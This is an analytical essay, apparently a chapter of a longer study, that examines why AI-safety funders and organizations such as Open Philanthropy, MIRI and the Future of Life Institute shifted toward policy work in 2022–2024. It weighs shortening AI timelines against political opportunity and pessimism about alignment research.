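One commenter answered that most of the funding for AI safety had already gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than that. Many staff thought those scenarios were easier to influence, so a grantmaker could reasonably prepare for AI within twenty years while thinking it would probably take longer. The commenter pointed to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. Karnofsky had put the chance of such AI within twenty years above 10%, and had written that without this belief he would not have ranked the cause so highly.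 The essay is good evidence because it dates from the time. The claim about most of the funding is weaker, because the commenter called it an impression, gave no grant totals and admitted to not knowing quite how to measure it.

Karnofsky, who also replied, had written on his blog Cold Takes in 2021 that the chance of transformative AI was more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. Those numbers were reassuring to Yudkowsky but startling to nearly everyone else at the time. By spring 2022, Karnofsky was pressing the case on outsiders. In Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he tells the economist Tyler Cowen that people shouldn't dismiss the broad conclusion just because the detailed debates are hard to follow, any more than they should dismiss climate science for that reason.

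In the 2025 exchange, Karnofsky wrote that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had been "plenty to motivate urgent action". Between 2016 and 2022, he wrote, he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He recalled that many of the people with the shortest timelines had wanted more aggressive funding of alignment research and less effort on policy, which was one piece of advice he was glad not to have taken.

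If Karnofsky's memory is accurate, it counts against the timeline explanation. By his account, people with shorter forecasts tended to be less enthusiastic about policy before ChatGPT, and the funder with the longer median forecast defended it. He was justifying his own record three years later, so his account deserves some skepticism. But it fits with simeon_c's argument in December 2022, made without that motive, that short timelines made work with national governments less promising. Something else must have changed before people with short timelines came to see policy as the urgent thing to do, perhaps how they rated governments or alignment research.

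The effective altruists at Oxford had a better defence than Open Philanthropy did. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher there, ran an exercise with staff of the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Each participant drew a probability curve for when AGI would arrive, without seeing anyone else's. Ord reported eight medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these was 2034, only seventeen years away. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that many other people, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, had timelines of ten to twenty years around then.

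A third participant, Matthew Barnett, objected that Yudkowsky had treated two milestones as one. Cotra had forecast the arrival of AI that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year, and Barnett still thought 2050 was a reasonable median for that milestone. A person could expect very capable AI much sooner without contradicting Cotra.

Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a funder who tells researchers the danger is probably decades off will get papers written to suit that view, whatever scenarios the grants are supposed to target, and that only ChatGPT "broke the logjam". The researcher from the funded centre, by contrast, remembered someone at Open Philanthropy refusing to reveal a personal opinion so that grantees wouldn't bend their work to fit it. This is only one anecdote, and grantees may still have guessed what that opinion was.

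If Yudkowsky's complaint is correct, it would support the timeline explanation, because it would mean that long timelines held back funding until late 2022. If his critics are correct, the largest funder was already acting on the possibility of early AI, so a shift in its median forecast should have changed its grants less than an outsider would guess.

### Lags and unpublished beliefs

If someone shortened their timelines in early 2022 but moved into policy in mid-2023, the delay needs explaining. Annual budgets, a shortage of good policy staff, or the need to persuade a board could account for it. A lag of about a year is believable, and Davidson's report took about that long to go from a working model to publication. But if a lag can be any length, any update can be used to explain any later move. An explanation that relies on a lag should therefore include what the person was doing in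 the meantime. Drafting a policy strategy would support it, and continuing the same research until an official called would count against it.

Publication dates understate how long people believed in short timelines before moving into policy. Cotra described her August 2022 post as a record of gradual changes over two years, not a response to a sudden shock, so most of her change of mind came before August. Some people also deliberately kept their views private. One commenter in the 2025 dispute recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but wouldn't say so openly, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to build and overlook the danger. For people like them, a move into policy in 2023 would have come five years after the belief, which makes it difficult to call the belief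 a trigger.

After November 2022 the problem reverses. If ChatGPT made short timelines respectable, as Yudkowsky says, then some people who announced shorter timelines in 2023 had held them for years but only then felt safe saying so. Their statements would look like evidence for the timeline explanation, but they would have spoken because the Overton window had widened.

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that many AI researchers did shorten their forecasts in 2023, and presumably so did some of the donors, executives and board members who approve new policy teams. The timing fits the timeline and opportunity explanations equally well, because officials became receptive in the same months. The record leaves the question largely unresolved even for a prominent decision-maker such as Karnofsky. In 2021 he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, and by December 2025 he gave it more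 than 50% by about 2031, but he did not say when in those four years his estimate changed.

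## What funders said about their reasons

Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding more policy work matter more than any other funder's, because it supplied so much of the field's money. Its staff wrote about them often, in blog posts, job advertisements and forum replies. In 2020 they were mostly worried that they did not know what to ask governments for, a concern that neither shorter timelines nor political opportunity covers.

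### Muehlhauser's doubts in 2020

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals", such as particular laws, would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. Even a successful campaign for a law could do harm. For example, stricter rules in America and Europe could push AI development toward countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress could make world politics more cooperative by making everyone richer, or it could leave too little time to make the technology safe.

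Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", because the effect could be positive or negative, and it can make a grant that otherwise looks good a poor choice. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit and otherwise does nothing. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If there is also a 30% chance that the grant does 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 each. A funder could reasonably reject this grant even if senators were eager to discuss AI.

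Open Philanthropy was unsure which laws would turn out to be best, so it mostly paid for things that would be useful whatever the answer. It funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, scholarships and career advice for people entering the field, and think tanks that advised governments. Muehlhauser later blamed the same uncertainty for delays in hiring, in a question session that Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) held on the Effective Altruism Forum.

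The 2020 post opened with a story that fits Kingdon's account. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation, and its experts briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar on the danger of loose Soviet weapons. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which one of the experts helped draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. The program eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the story only to show how much technology governance can achieve. Still, a funder who found it inspiring had a reason, years before ChatGPT, to pay experts to be ready when politicians became interested.

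### FTX, Meta shares and the winter of 2022–23

The FTX Future Fund was the exchange founder's vehicle for giving to work on AI risk and pandemics. On 10 November 2022, as FTX failed and twenty days before ChatGPT came out, Karnofsky (2022), in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, paused most new commitments in what Open Philanthropy then called its longtermist portfolio. This covered AI, pandemics and the growth of the effective altruism community. (Open Philanthropy renamed it Global Catastrophic Risks in 2023.)

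The FTX Foundation had given away $160 million by that September, according to a Forbes figure cited in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*. Berger later wrote that his staff at Open Philanthropy had been predicting, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the Future Fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. The fund's collapse led them to cut their estimate of the field's future funding by more than half.

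Where they lacked better data, they assumed that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its funding. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the total, so if the total halves, the next dollar does twice as much good. This is because it can go to a better project that the lost money would have paid for. The collapse therefore more than doubled their estimate of the good an extra grant could do.

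They nevertheless became stricter at first. Karnofsky (2023) lifted the pause in January, in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, after staff had ranked nearly all the grants of the previous eighteen months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own spending would clearly have met the new standard, and another 30% would have under certain conditions. A stricter standard is consistent with wanting to spend more. FTX's applicants were looking for a new funder, so good projects were competing for less money and mediocre ones lost out. Karnofsky expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise.

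The fall in share prices in 2022 also helped catastrophic-risk work relative to global health. Open Philanthropy's assets lost about half their value that year, largely because its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, owned a lot of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Berger explained that many health grants were about equally good and only just worth making, so a slightly higher standard ruled out many of them. Catastrophic-risk grants varied much more, and the best ones stayed well above any plausible standard.

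Open Philanthropy decided in the fall of 2022 to reconsider how it split its money between the two portfolios. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger attributed the decision to the lost assets and to the catastrophic-risk programs' growing ability to spend money well. Neither reason involves ChatGPT, a forecast or a government.

The FTX collapse doesn't fully explain the move into policy. The logarithm argument applies equally to a think tank, an interpretability team and a laboratory working on pandemics. It can explain why a funder would want to spend more on all three, but not why the think tank would get a bigger share, unless FTX had been unusually generous to think tanks. Berger didn't say that it had.

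### Karnofsky and Moskovitz in February 2023

Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI* that he would leave grantmaking for at least a few months. This was on 23 February 2023, three weeks before GPT-4. He was very worried that transformative AI might arrive soon, possibly within the decade. He did not think this was more than 50% likely, but it was "too likely for my comfort". He planned to start with safety standards, under which AI companies would agree not to build or release a system if a systematic evaluation found it too dangerous. The companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might do so later.

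When a reader asked Karnofsky whether his timelines had shortened, he answered that timelines were part of the reason, along with "the opportunities I see" and the point that Open Philanthropy had reached as an organization. The opportunity he had described was some AI companies' interest in regulating themselves, not a government's interest in regulating them, so his answer supports the political-opportunity explanation less than it first seems to. He had also been preparing for more than a year to hand over the organization. His answer is good evidence about his own career, and it shows that a person worried about short timelines could go first to the companies, as simeon_c had recommended two months earlier.

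Moskovitz joined the same discussion after a reader asked whether giving to reduce existential risk would decrease under Berger, who had run the global health side. He replied that he expected it to increase. He wrote that they were underfunding the area, both because the FTX fund no longer existed and because he had "updated towards shorter AI timelines in the past ~5 years". They had also spent less than their full theoretical budget the year before.

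This is the best evidence in the funders' statements that timelines affected funding. He was writing about his own money, before GPT-4 came out, and nobody in that exchange had asked him about timelines. But he was explaining a larger budget for existential risk as a whole, including pandemics, and did not mention policy. The change he described had also begun around 2018, so ChatGPT could only have been the last part of it.

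### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

In April 2023 Muehlhauser published twelve ideas for American policy, which Lizka (2023) reposted in full as *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*. Muehlhauser recalled his earlier remark about intermediate goals and added, "Much has changed since then".

Three of Muehlhauser's ideas concerned the specialized chips that companies use to train large models. He wanted the government to require security features that would let inspectors check how a company was using the chips, to track the chips and license anyone who gathered a large number of them, and to ensure that someone could quickly shut down a large computing cluster. For the most capable models, he also wanted licenses for developers, strict security against theft, testing by independent auditors, and export controls.

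Companies would have to report certain accidents and near misses, and the law would clarify when they were liable for harm. The remaining ideas were public funding for defensive information security and for some kinds of alignment and evaluation research, and a narrow antitrust exemption so that rival companies could cooperate on safety.

Muehlhauser did not say exactly what had changed, but two of his remarks support the opportunity explanation. "In the wake of recent AI advances and discussion", he wrote, many people had been asking him for ideas of this kind. He also warned readers not to rule out an idea because it looked politically hopeless, since recent events had shown how quickly and unexpectedly politics could shift. The first remark is especially useful because it shows that he was responding to demand for proposals.

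He had also become less uncertain about what to ask for. A year earlier he had weakly favored government subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but by April 2023 he weakly opposed them, partly because they would probably bring advanced AI sooner. He treated the October 2022 US controls on chip exports as a model for other policies, with the United States acting first and then persuading other countries to follow. These controls predate ChatGPT, so the US government had already shown that it would intervene in the AI supply chain for its own reasons.

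Muehlhauser deliberately left out rules that would slow AI but do nothing else useful, because he thought it more important to create the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which he expected later. This suggests that his list didn't come from a sudden fear of an early deadline, which should have produced many ways to slow AI immediately. Timelines were still part of his thinking, since he called the risk urgent and counted buying time as a benefit of the ideas he chose, but he didn't say that his own timelines had changed.

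As far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve ideas in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately. In Kingdon's terms, the political conditions were ready before the proposals were. Six months later, Biden's executive order included weaker versions of several of the ideas, with reporting requirements instead of licenses. As Muehlhauser pointed out, none of the ideas was original to him, so the similarity is weak evidence that his list had any effect.

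He gave the list as his personal opinion and disclosed that he sat on the board of Anthropic, one of the companies its proposals would regulate. Tyler Cowen objected that requiring security features on chips sounded like a plan for "a complete surveillance society". Publishing policy ideas gives a funder's critics something specific to attack, which probably affected how Open Philanthropy wrote about policy afterward.

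Open Philanthropy had not settled its view of timelines that spring. It was offering prizes of up to $50,000 for the essays that best informed its judges about when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It could have acted on a shorter forecast while still testing it, but the contest makes it less likely that the whole organization had settled on a new date and reorganized around it.

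### The hiring post and Berger's review of 2023

In late September 2023, Open Philanthropy advertised jobs on all its catastrophic-risk teams, including one making grants for American AI policy advocacy. Coefficient Giving's *Open Philanthropy is hiring for multiple roles across our Global Catastrophic Risks* (2023) attributed the need for staff to "the global boom of interest in AI risk" and to the previous year's loss of capital. There were more opportunities to fund than a year before, but less money in total. The teams had turned down promising applications because nobody had time to investigate them.

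The advertisement did not mention timelines. It used "opportunities" to mean projects worth funding, which is broader than political openings. When interest in AI risk rises, more officials want advice and more machine learning researchers want grants, and Open Philanthropy was hiring for both.

Berger's review of 2023, published in March 2024, is the fullest statement of the organization's reasons. He explained why it would move more of its money to catastrophic risks in terms of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He thought AI risk had become less neglected in one sense, since newspapers now wrote about it constantly, but few other philanthropists were funding work on it, so he was as eager as before to fund it. On tractability, he cited new legislation, international meetings, the safety institutes and the wider Overton window.

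On importance, Berger said the AI breakthroughs of the past couple of years had surprised him more than they had some of his colleagues, who had already assumed a high probability of such breakthroughs. Continued rapid progress had led him to "expect more transformative outcomes from AI". This isn't quite a statement about timelines, because an effect can be larger without coming sooner. He gave only one timeframe, saying that AI seemed likely to have a vast effect on society "over the next few decades".

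The difference between Berger and his colleagues is the closest thing in this record to a controlled comparison. The AI specialists' expectations had changed little, yet their teams wanted to expand as much as anyone, so they didn't need a new forecast to want growth. But Berger, who came from the global health side and became sole chief executive in July 2023, had more influence over the budget, and his expectations had changed. The specialists may well have been responding to political opportunity, while Berger, who approved their plans, was responding to faster AI progress.

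He also reported that the expansion in 2023 had been "more about staffing than funding". Grants for catastrophic risks grew little that year, after growing more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. The number of program staff had only doubled over the same period, so by the time governments became interested, there were too few people to find and assess new projects. Most of the growth in money therefore came before ChatGPT. This fits gradually shortening timelines better than it fits the events of 2023, although a young program with a rich donor would probably have grown anyway. Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double this spending over the next few years, if it could find enough good grants.

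### Money for technical research

Open Philanthropy's technical grants rose, which is evidence that it did not replace technical research with policy. Cotra, who had moved from forecasting to running these grants, estimated in *New roles on my team* (published as Ajeya, 2023) that they totaled about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount in 2023 by mid-October. Both figures were well above those of the preceding years. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported about $50 million for 2024. Across all causes, Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in 2022 and over $750 million in 2023.

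Cotra gave no comparable total for governance. Even a full list of grants would be hard to sort by type of work because, as Muehlhauser pointed out in 2020, many grants supported organizations that did several types.

The staff numbers were much more lopsided. Until a week before Cotra's post, she was the only person working mainly on technical grants, while the governance team had five people. This gap was partly an accident rather than a preference for policy, because all three previous technical grantmakers had left for other jobs in 2021. Cotra began making grants in October 2022, and FTX collapsed the next month. She then spent nearly all her time on emergency grants to organizations that had lost FTX funding, and did not return to normal work until late January. So the collapse may have affected the balance between technical and policy work after all, by taking up the time of the one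 person who could have expanded the technical side.

Another reason came out only in March 2025, when Berger said that Open Philanthropy should have expanded its technical grants sooner. It had not done so partly because it struggled to hire senior people, and partly because of "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending". That disappointment is a mild form of pessimism about alignment research, one of the rival causes, but Berger didn't say that alignment was hopeless. He also said that he had been slow to see how more capable models made new experiments possible.

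In the same review, he wrote that timelines to transformative AI had "seemingly shortened" and asked whether Moskovitz's foundation should therefore spend its money significantly faster. He did not argue that it should spend more of it on policy.

Sorting the reasons by what they can justify makes the gap clearer:

| Reason | Given by | Favors more money for catastrophic risks? | Favors policy over technical research? |
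|---|---|---|---|
| FTX's collapse left good projects without funding | Karnofsky, Berger, Moskovitz | Yes | No |
| Open Philanthropy's assets fell | Berger | Yes, relative to global health | No |
| Timelines shortened | Moskovitz | Yes | Only if policy works faster |
| AI seemed likely to change the world more | Berger | Yes | No |
| Governments were acting and the Overton window had widened | Berger | Yes | Yes |
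| Past technical grants had disappointed | Berger | No | Yes |

Of the reasons that staff gave at the time, only the political one supports policy work without a further assumption. But Berger was comparing catastrophic risks with global health, so he had no need to explain how he would divide the AI budget. The fact that he didn't give timelines as a reason for policy work is therefore much weaker evidence against them than a statement that they had played no part would be.

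### Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund

Other funders' reasons are useful for checking Open Philanthropy's, but their giving did not offset its own. Open Philanthropy advised other philanthropists interested in AI risk, each of whom gave far less to the issue every year than it did.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had backed policy work for much longer than most funders. He co-founded both the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Manifold podcast episode *Jaan Tallinn*. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a concrete commitment covering his giving from 2020 to 2024, so a large donation from him in 2023 may have been one he promised before ChatGPT came out. In the podcast, he discussed the acceleration toward AGI, the call for a moratorium and his policy goals. Discussing these together fits the timeline explanation,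 but Tallinn had been worried for a decade, so it can't show what changed in 2023.

Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose published grant list gives little evidence of his reasons. In 2026, for example, the fund listed a $429,000 grant from Tallinn to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy think tank, with general support as the stated purpose. A donor could have made that grant because they expected AGI in three years or because they had just met a receptive minister.

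The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund that distributes donations to projects on existential risk, added a note in June 2023 to its *April 2023* (2023) grant report. In it, a grantmaker reconsidered $200,000 given to a prediction-market company. The grantmaker thought the same sum was arguably much more costly than a year before, because so much effective altruist funding had disappeared. This is Open Philanthropy's FTX argument on a smaller scale, and neither concerns policy.

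A commenter under Karnofsky's January 2023 post, who worked with an incubator for new charities, had recently criticized the Long-Term Future Fund for ignoring policy work and wrote that other funders had started looking at the area as a result. If so, a complaint on a forum moved some money toward policy before GPT-4, the pause letter or the summit. The commenter also believed that Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams had never funded policy outside the United States. Others replied by citing a recent grant in Australia and listing policy groups that Open Philanthropy already supported, including the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain. Even someone close to the field had underestimated how much policy work its largest funder was paying for before the supposed move into policy.

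### Reasons for critics, applicants and donors

Each writer wanted to persuade particular readers. The September 2023 post was a job advertisement, and it tried to convince applicants that the work mattered by stressing how many good projects were going unexamined. Moskovitz was reassuring someone who feared a cut. By March 2024 Berger was also writing for journalists, some of whom had suggested that Open Philanthropy had too much influence over AI policy. He replied that the organization supported people who disagreed deeply with one another, and that he wanted more funders to join in.

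Berger had little to gain by exaggerating the political motive. It is slightly embarrassing to tell people who suspect you of buying influence that you are giving more because governments have become easier to influence, so his point about tractability is more believable. His vagueness about dates is weaker evidence of his reasons, because a specific and alarming forecast would have given the same critics more to write about.

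The reasons also changed with the political climate. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later essay by Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who had become Open Philanthropy's president, described how the field had changed since the organization's early years. It cited rapid progress in AI, wider agreement about the worst risks, experimental evidence of models misbehaving, and AI's growing importance in geopolitics. It did not list governments' willingness to listen, which had been central to Berger's case in 2024, and it mentioned a new and well-financed opposition to many safety efforts. The list introduced an argument that more donors should fund the field, and citing a political opening that had partly closed would not have helped that argument.

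An essay like this could leave out the political opening even if it had mattered. Similarly, the 2023 job advertisement didn't mention timelines, but people at Open Philanthropy may still have been thinking about them. Seven months before the advertisement, Open Philanthropy's main donor had named shorter timelines as a reason to spend more, in a reply on a forum where most readers already shared his worry.

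## What established organizations said when they changed direction

Open Philanthropy funded policy work before ChatGPT and decided to fund more afterward. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, changed direction much more sharply. It had spent most of its history on alignment research, but in 2023 it made policy and public communication its top priorities. Its leaders had also written at length about how little hope they had left for alignment. MIRI is therefore the best case for testing a rival to both main explanations, which is that safety organizations moved into policy because they had lost faith in technical research.

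### MIRI's pessimism before 2023

Pessimism at MIRI predates ChatGPT. In 2014 Nate Soares, who later ran the institute, reportedly saw only a 5% chance of building adequate safeguards into advanced AI. MIRI still began a new, engineering-heavy research program in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this program had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI quoted this statement three years later in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

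MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It kept some research going, helped set up an office for other safety groups and published long explanations of its leaders' views. Its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to a review it published at the end of 2024. Losing faith in research therefore led MIRI to shrink at first, and it set up no policy department in those years.

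On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay whose title presented "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should try to improve its chances a little without expecting to win. The title was an April Fools' joke, but a colleague explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that the essay gave Yudkowsky's honest view, though it was not MIRI policy. The staff also disagreed about the risk. When the colleague surveyed them a year earlier, only five researchers replied, and their estimates ranged from 66% to 98%.

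Yudkowsky defined dignity as an increase in the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling earns one point. Going from a 50% chance to about 67% doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% very nearly doubles them too, so it earns about the same point, even though it saves the world in only one more case out of a thousand. On this scale, a plan that will probably fail is still well worth trying if the alternatives are even less likely to work. The essay's logic would have supported a campaign for a worldwide ban on advanced AI if Yudkowsky had thought such a campaign less hopeless than research.

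In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world a year or so later. He advised people to stay realistic and be ready to use unexpected luck. When a reader asked what people should do, someone at MIRI suggested clearer thinking, franker conversation among scientists, new approaches to alignment, and research teams that could exploit a breakthrough. They expected any good surprise to come in alignment and did not mention governments.

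Another participant in the discussion explained why the field had avoided politicians for a decade. The field argued that AI would be very powerful and that this could be very dangerous, but a politician might hear only the first part and make things worse. This resembles Muehlhauser's worry that even a successful policy campaign could do harm, and it would have held MIRI back from policy work however bad the research looked.

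### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter of March 2023 because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March TIME published his alternative, an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every specialized chip sold. They would have to be willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules, even at some risk of nuclear war.

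His friends had told him that when people outside the AI industry first heard about extinction risk, they said maybe nobody should build the technology. This gave him "a tiny flash of hope" after twenty years of trying to persuade the industry. It was a small opportunity of a sort, but it came from ordinary people with no power over AI. Two days after publication, he added a note saying that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. He called it a last resort and said he had spent those twenty years trying to ensure there were other options.

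The article counts somewhat against the opportunity explanation, because Yudkowsky made his demand before any government had shown interest in it and while he still expected it to fail. But he had been just as pessimistic a year earlier and had written nothing like it. In March 2023, by contrast, GPT-4 was two weeks old, the pause letter was in the news, and a national magazine wanted to hear from him.

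### MIRI's strategy update of January 2024

Malo Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, wrote the update. He believed alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. However, ChatGPT and other events of 2023 seemed to have shifted the Overton window, and policymakers were now discussing extinction. He therefore thought governments had become more likely to hold back the development of smarter-than-human AI. He still considered policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed to him even less likely to work. So MIRI would prioritize policy and communications over research, but continue to do all three.

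His evidence for the shift was partly MIRI's own work. Yudkowsky had given a podcast interview that February, and the TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's site for a week. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, added that the article had prompted questions at a White House press briefing. This attention is weak evidence of a political opening because MIRI generated it, but an invitation from the Senate is better evidence. In December 2023 Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a bipartisan Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking each of them for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

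The institute wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If that wasn't achievable, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Muehlhauser had similarly preferred creating the ability to slow AI over slowing it immediately.

Judging by the dates, the political opening seems to have triggered MIRI's change of direction. Its leaders had given up on their main research program by the end of 2020, but this led to no policy work for more than two years. The institute changed its priorities within a year after the public and some officials began to listen. It had previously considered an international halt, but thought it so difficult that even alignment looked more promising.

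The documents from that period don't support the objection that the two years were simply a lag and that an institute looking for a new plan would have reached policy eventually. They contain plenty of ideas about alignment and candid communication among scientists, but no draft of a policy program. A stronger objection is that pessimism was still growing. Bourgon gave two reasons for MIRI's change of mind about an international agreement, and the first was that its hope of a technical solution in time had declined further. But a much larger loss of hope in 2020 had not moved the institute into policy, so a smaller one is unlikely to have triggered the move three years later.

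MIRI's pessimism about alignment was probably still necessary for its move into policy. In the discussion under the update, someone who appears to have been on MIRI's staff wrote that without the premise that alignment would not be solved in time, they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". An institute that still believed in its research could have seen the same Senate forum and continued that research. Neither pessimism nor political opportunity was therefore enough alone to move MIRI, which had been pessimistic for years before the opportunity came in 2023.

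Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote. She agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought the institute's strength beyond that was research. She saw less political opportunity than her colleagues did and did not count on much regulatory success in the next one to three years. She wanted more technical work on safety standards, aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies.

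Timelines are a modest part of the update. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and Bourgon listed this first among the developments that had changed MIRI's mind. But he also wrote "We already had short timelines", and described the models mainly as a sign that AGI might need few or no new algorithms. In a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast put AGI nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

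In May 2024 MIRI said it still had to create the political opening for the policy it wanted. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024), who managed the institute's communications, wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window instead of shifting it. Duleba expected ordinary politics to reduce most legislation to useless compromises, and thought governments would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that the alternative was everyone's death. On this view, the events of 2023 had shown that public opinion could move but had not made MIRI's preferred policy politically possible.

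### Too little time, or too hard a problem

"Alignment won't be solved in time" can mean that AI is arriving too soon or that alignment is too difficult, and only the first is about timelines. Yudkowsky roughly estimated the difficulty in his article, writing that the field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to GPT-4, and that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long.

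Taken together with the poll, this view means that if alignment needs thirty years, the research finishes twenty-one years late if AGI is nine years away and still ten years late if AGI is twenty years away. Someone with this view could shorten their timelines from twenty years to nine and have no new reason to prefer policy, since they already expected the research to miss the deadline. For someone who thinks alignment needs fifteen years, the same revision turns likely success into likely failure. Real beliefs are spread over many dates, so the revision would matter a little even to someone whose estimate is thirty years. MIRI's pessimism should therefore count as a separate cause from shorter timelines.

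Yudkowsky and Soares believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted a halt to allow time to find ways to make people smarter first, for example by running human minds on computers. Several of their colleagues had more hope for ordinary alignment research.

Some readers of the update thought MIRI was far too sure. One argued that alignment might take ten years or less, because perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, and many of those shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, until Einstein showed that they had been asking the wrong question. The reader argued that a field can likewise look stuck for a long time and then advance suddenly, and that the growing enthusiasm for policy would leave fewer people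 trying to solve alignment.

Another critic had disputed MIRI's confidence since 2011 but still supported something like a pause. The critic saw about a 50% chance of losing most of the future's value because alignment failed and, if alignment succeeded, about a 50% chance of losing it some other way, for a total of roughly 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). So although extreme pessimism mattered to MIRI, a person can want governments to stop AI development while thinking alignment has an even chance of success.

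Other organizations did not share this pessimism about technical safety research, at least in public. The pause letter asked for more public funding for such research, which suggests that its supporters did not consider it hopeless.

### The Future of Life Institute's reasons

The Future of Life Institute had worked on European AI policy since at least 2021, so in 2023 it was raising its ambitions more than changing direction. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March and published within days of the letter, gave both shorter timelines and political opportunity as reasons. Staff wrote that they assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many people had expected, though they conceded that they might be wrong. They also wrote that the letter and the pause could help direct political will toward longer-term reforms, and claimed that this had already begun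 because UNESCO had used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics.

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the policy brief that followed on 12 April, argues instead that a pause would let governments catch up, because AI was developing at "breakneck pace" while governance was "generally slow and deliberate". This argument concerns relative speed and does not depend on when transformative AI arrives. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 could accept it, provided they thought each new model was doing harm faster than legislators could respond.

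Much of the brief drew on existing proposals. It recommended seven measures, including independent audits before companies could deploy certain powerful systems, and strict liability, under which developers of general-purpose AI would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Companies would get access to large amounts of computing power only after a full risk assessment. The brief's proposal for new national regulators relied on a blueprint that the economist Anton Korinek had published in December 2021, and its proposal for monitoring computing power cited evidence that a British think tank had submitted in August 2022. The institute described the list as largely a consensus among AI policy experts. This fits Kingdon's account of advocates, who bring out old proposals when somebody finally asks for them, although Muehlhauser warned in the month the brief was published that such ideas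 still lacked the detail a government would need.

Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited it with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That same day The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, the co-founder who organized the letter, had not expected it to stop companies from working on more powerful models. This is hard to reconcile with the March FAQ, which said the "central hope" was that companies would pause and coordinate, though Tegmark may have hoped for a pause without expecting one. If his recollection is right, the letter was from the start more an attempt to create a political opening than a response to an approaching deadline.

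### The Center for AI Safety's single sentence

The Center for AI Safety explained its May 2023 statement almost entirely in terms of what people felt able to say. In its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center said it hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window". In the introduction to the *Statement on AI Risk* itself, it observed that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, even though experts, journalists and policymakers were increasingly discussing AI. The statement was meant to create common knowledge, so that everyone would know that many experts were worried and know that everyone else knew it too. A researcher who worries privately, and assumes that hardly anyone agrees, has good reason to keep quiet until others publicly sign their names.

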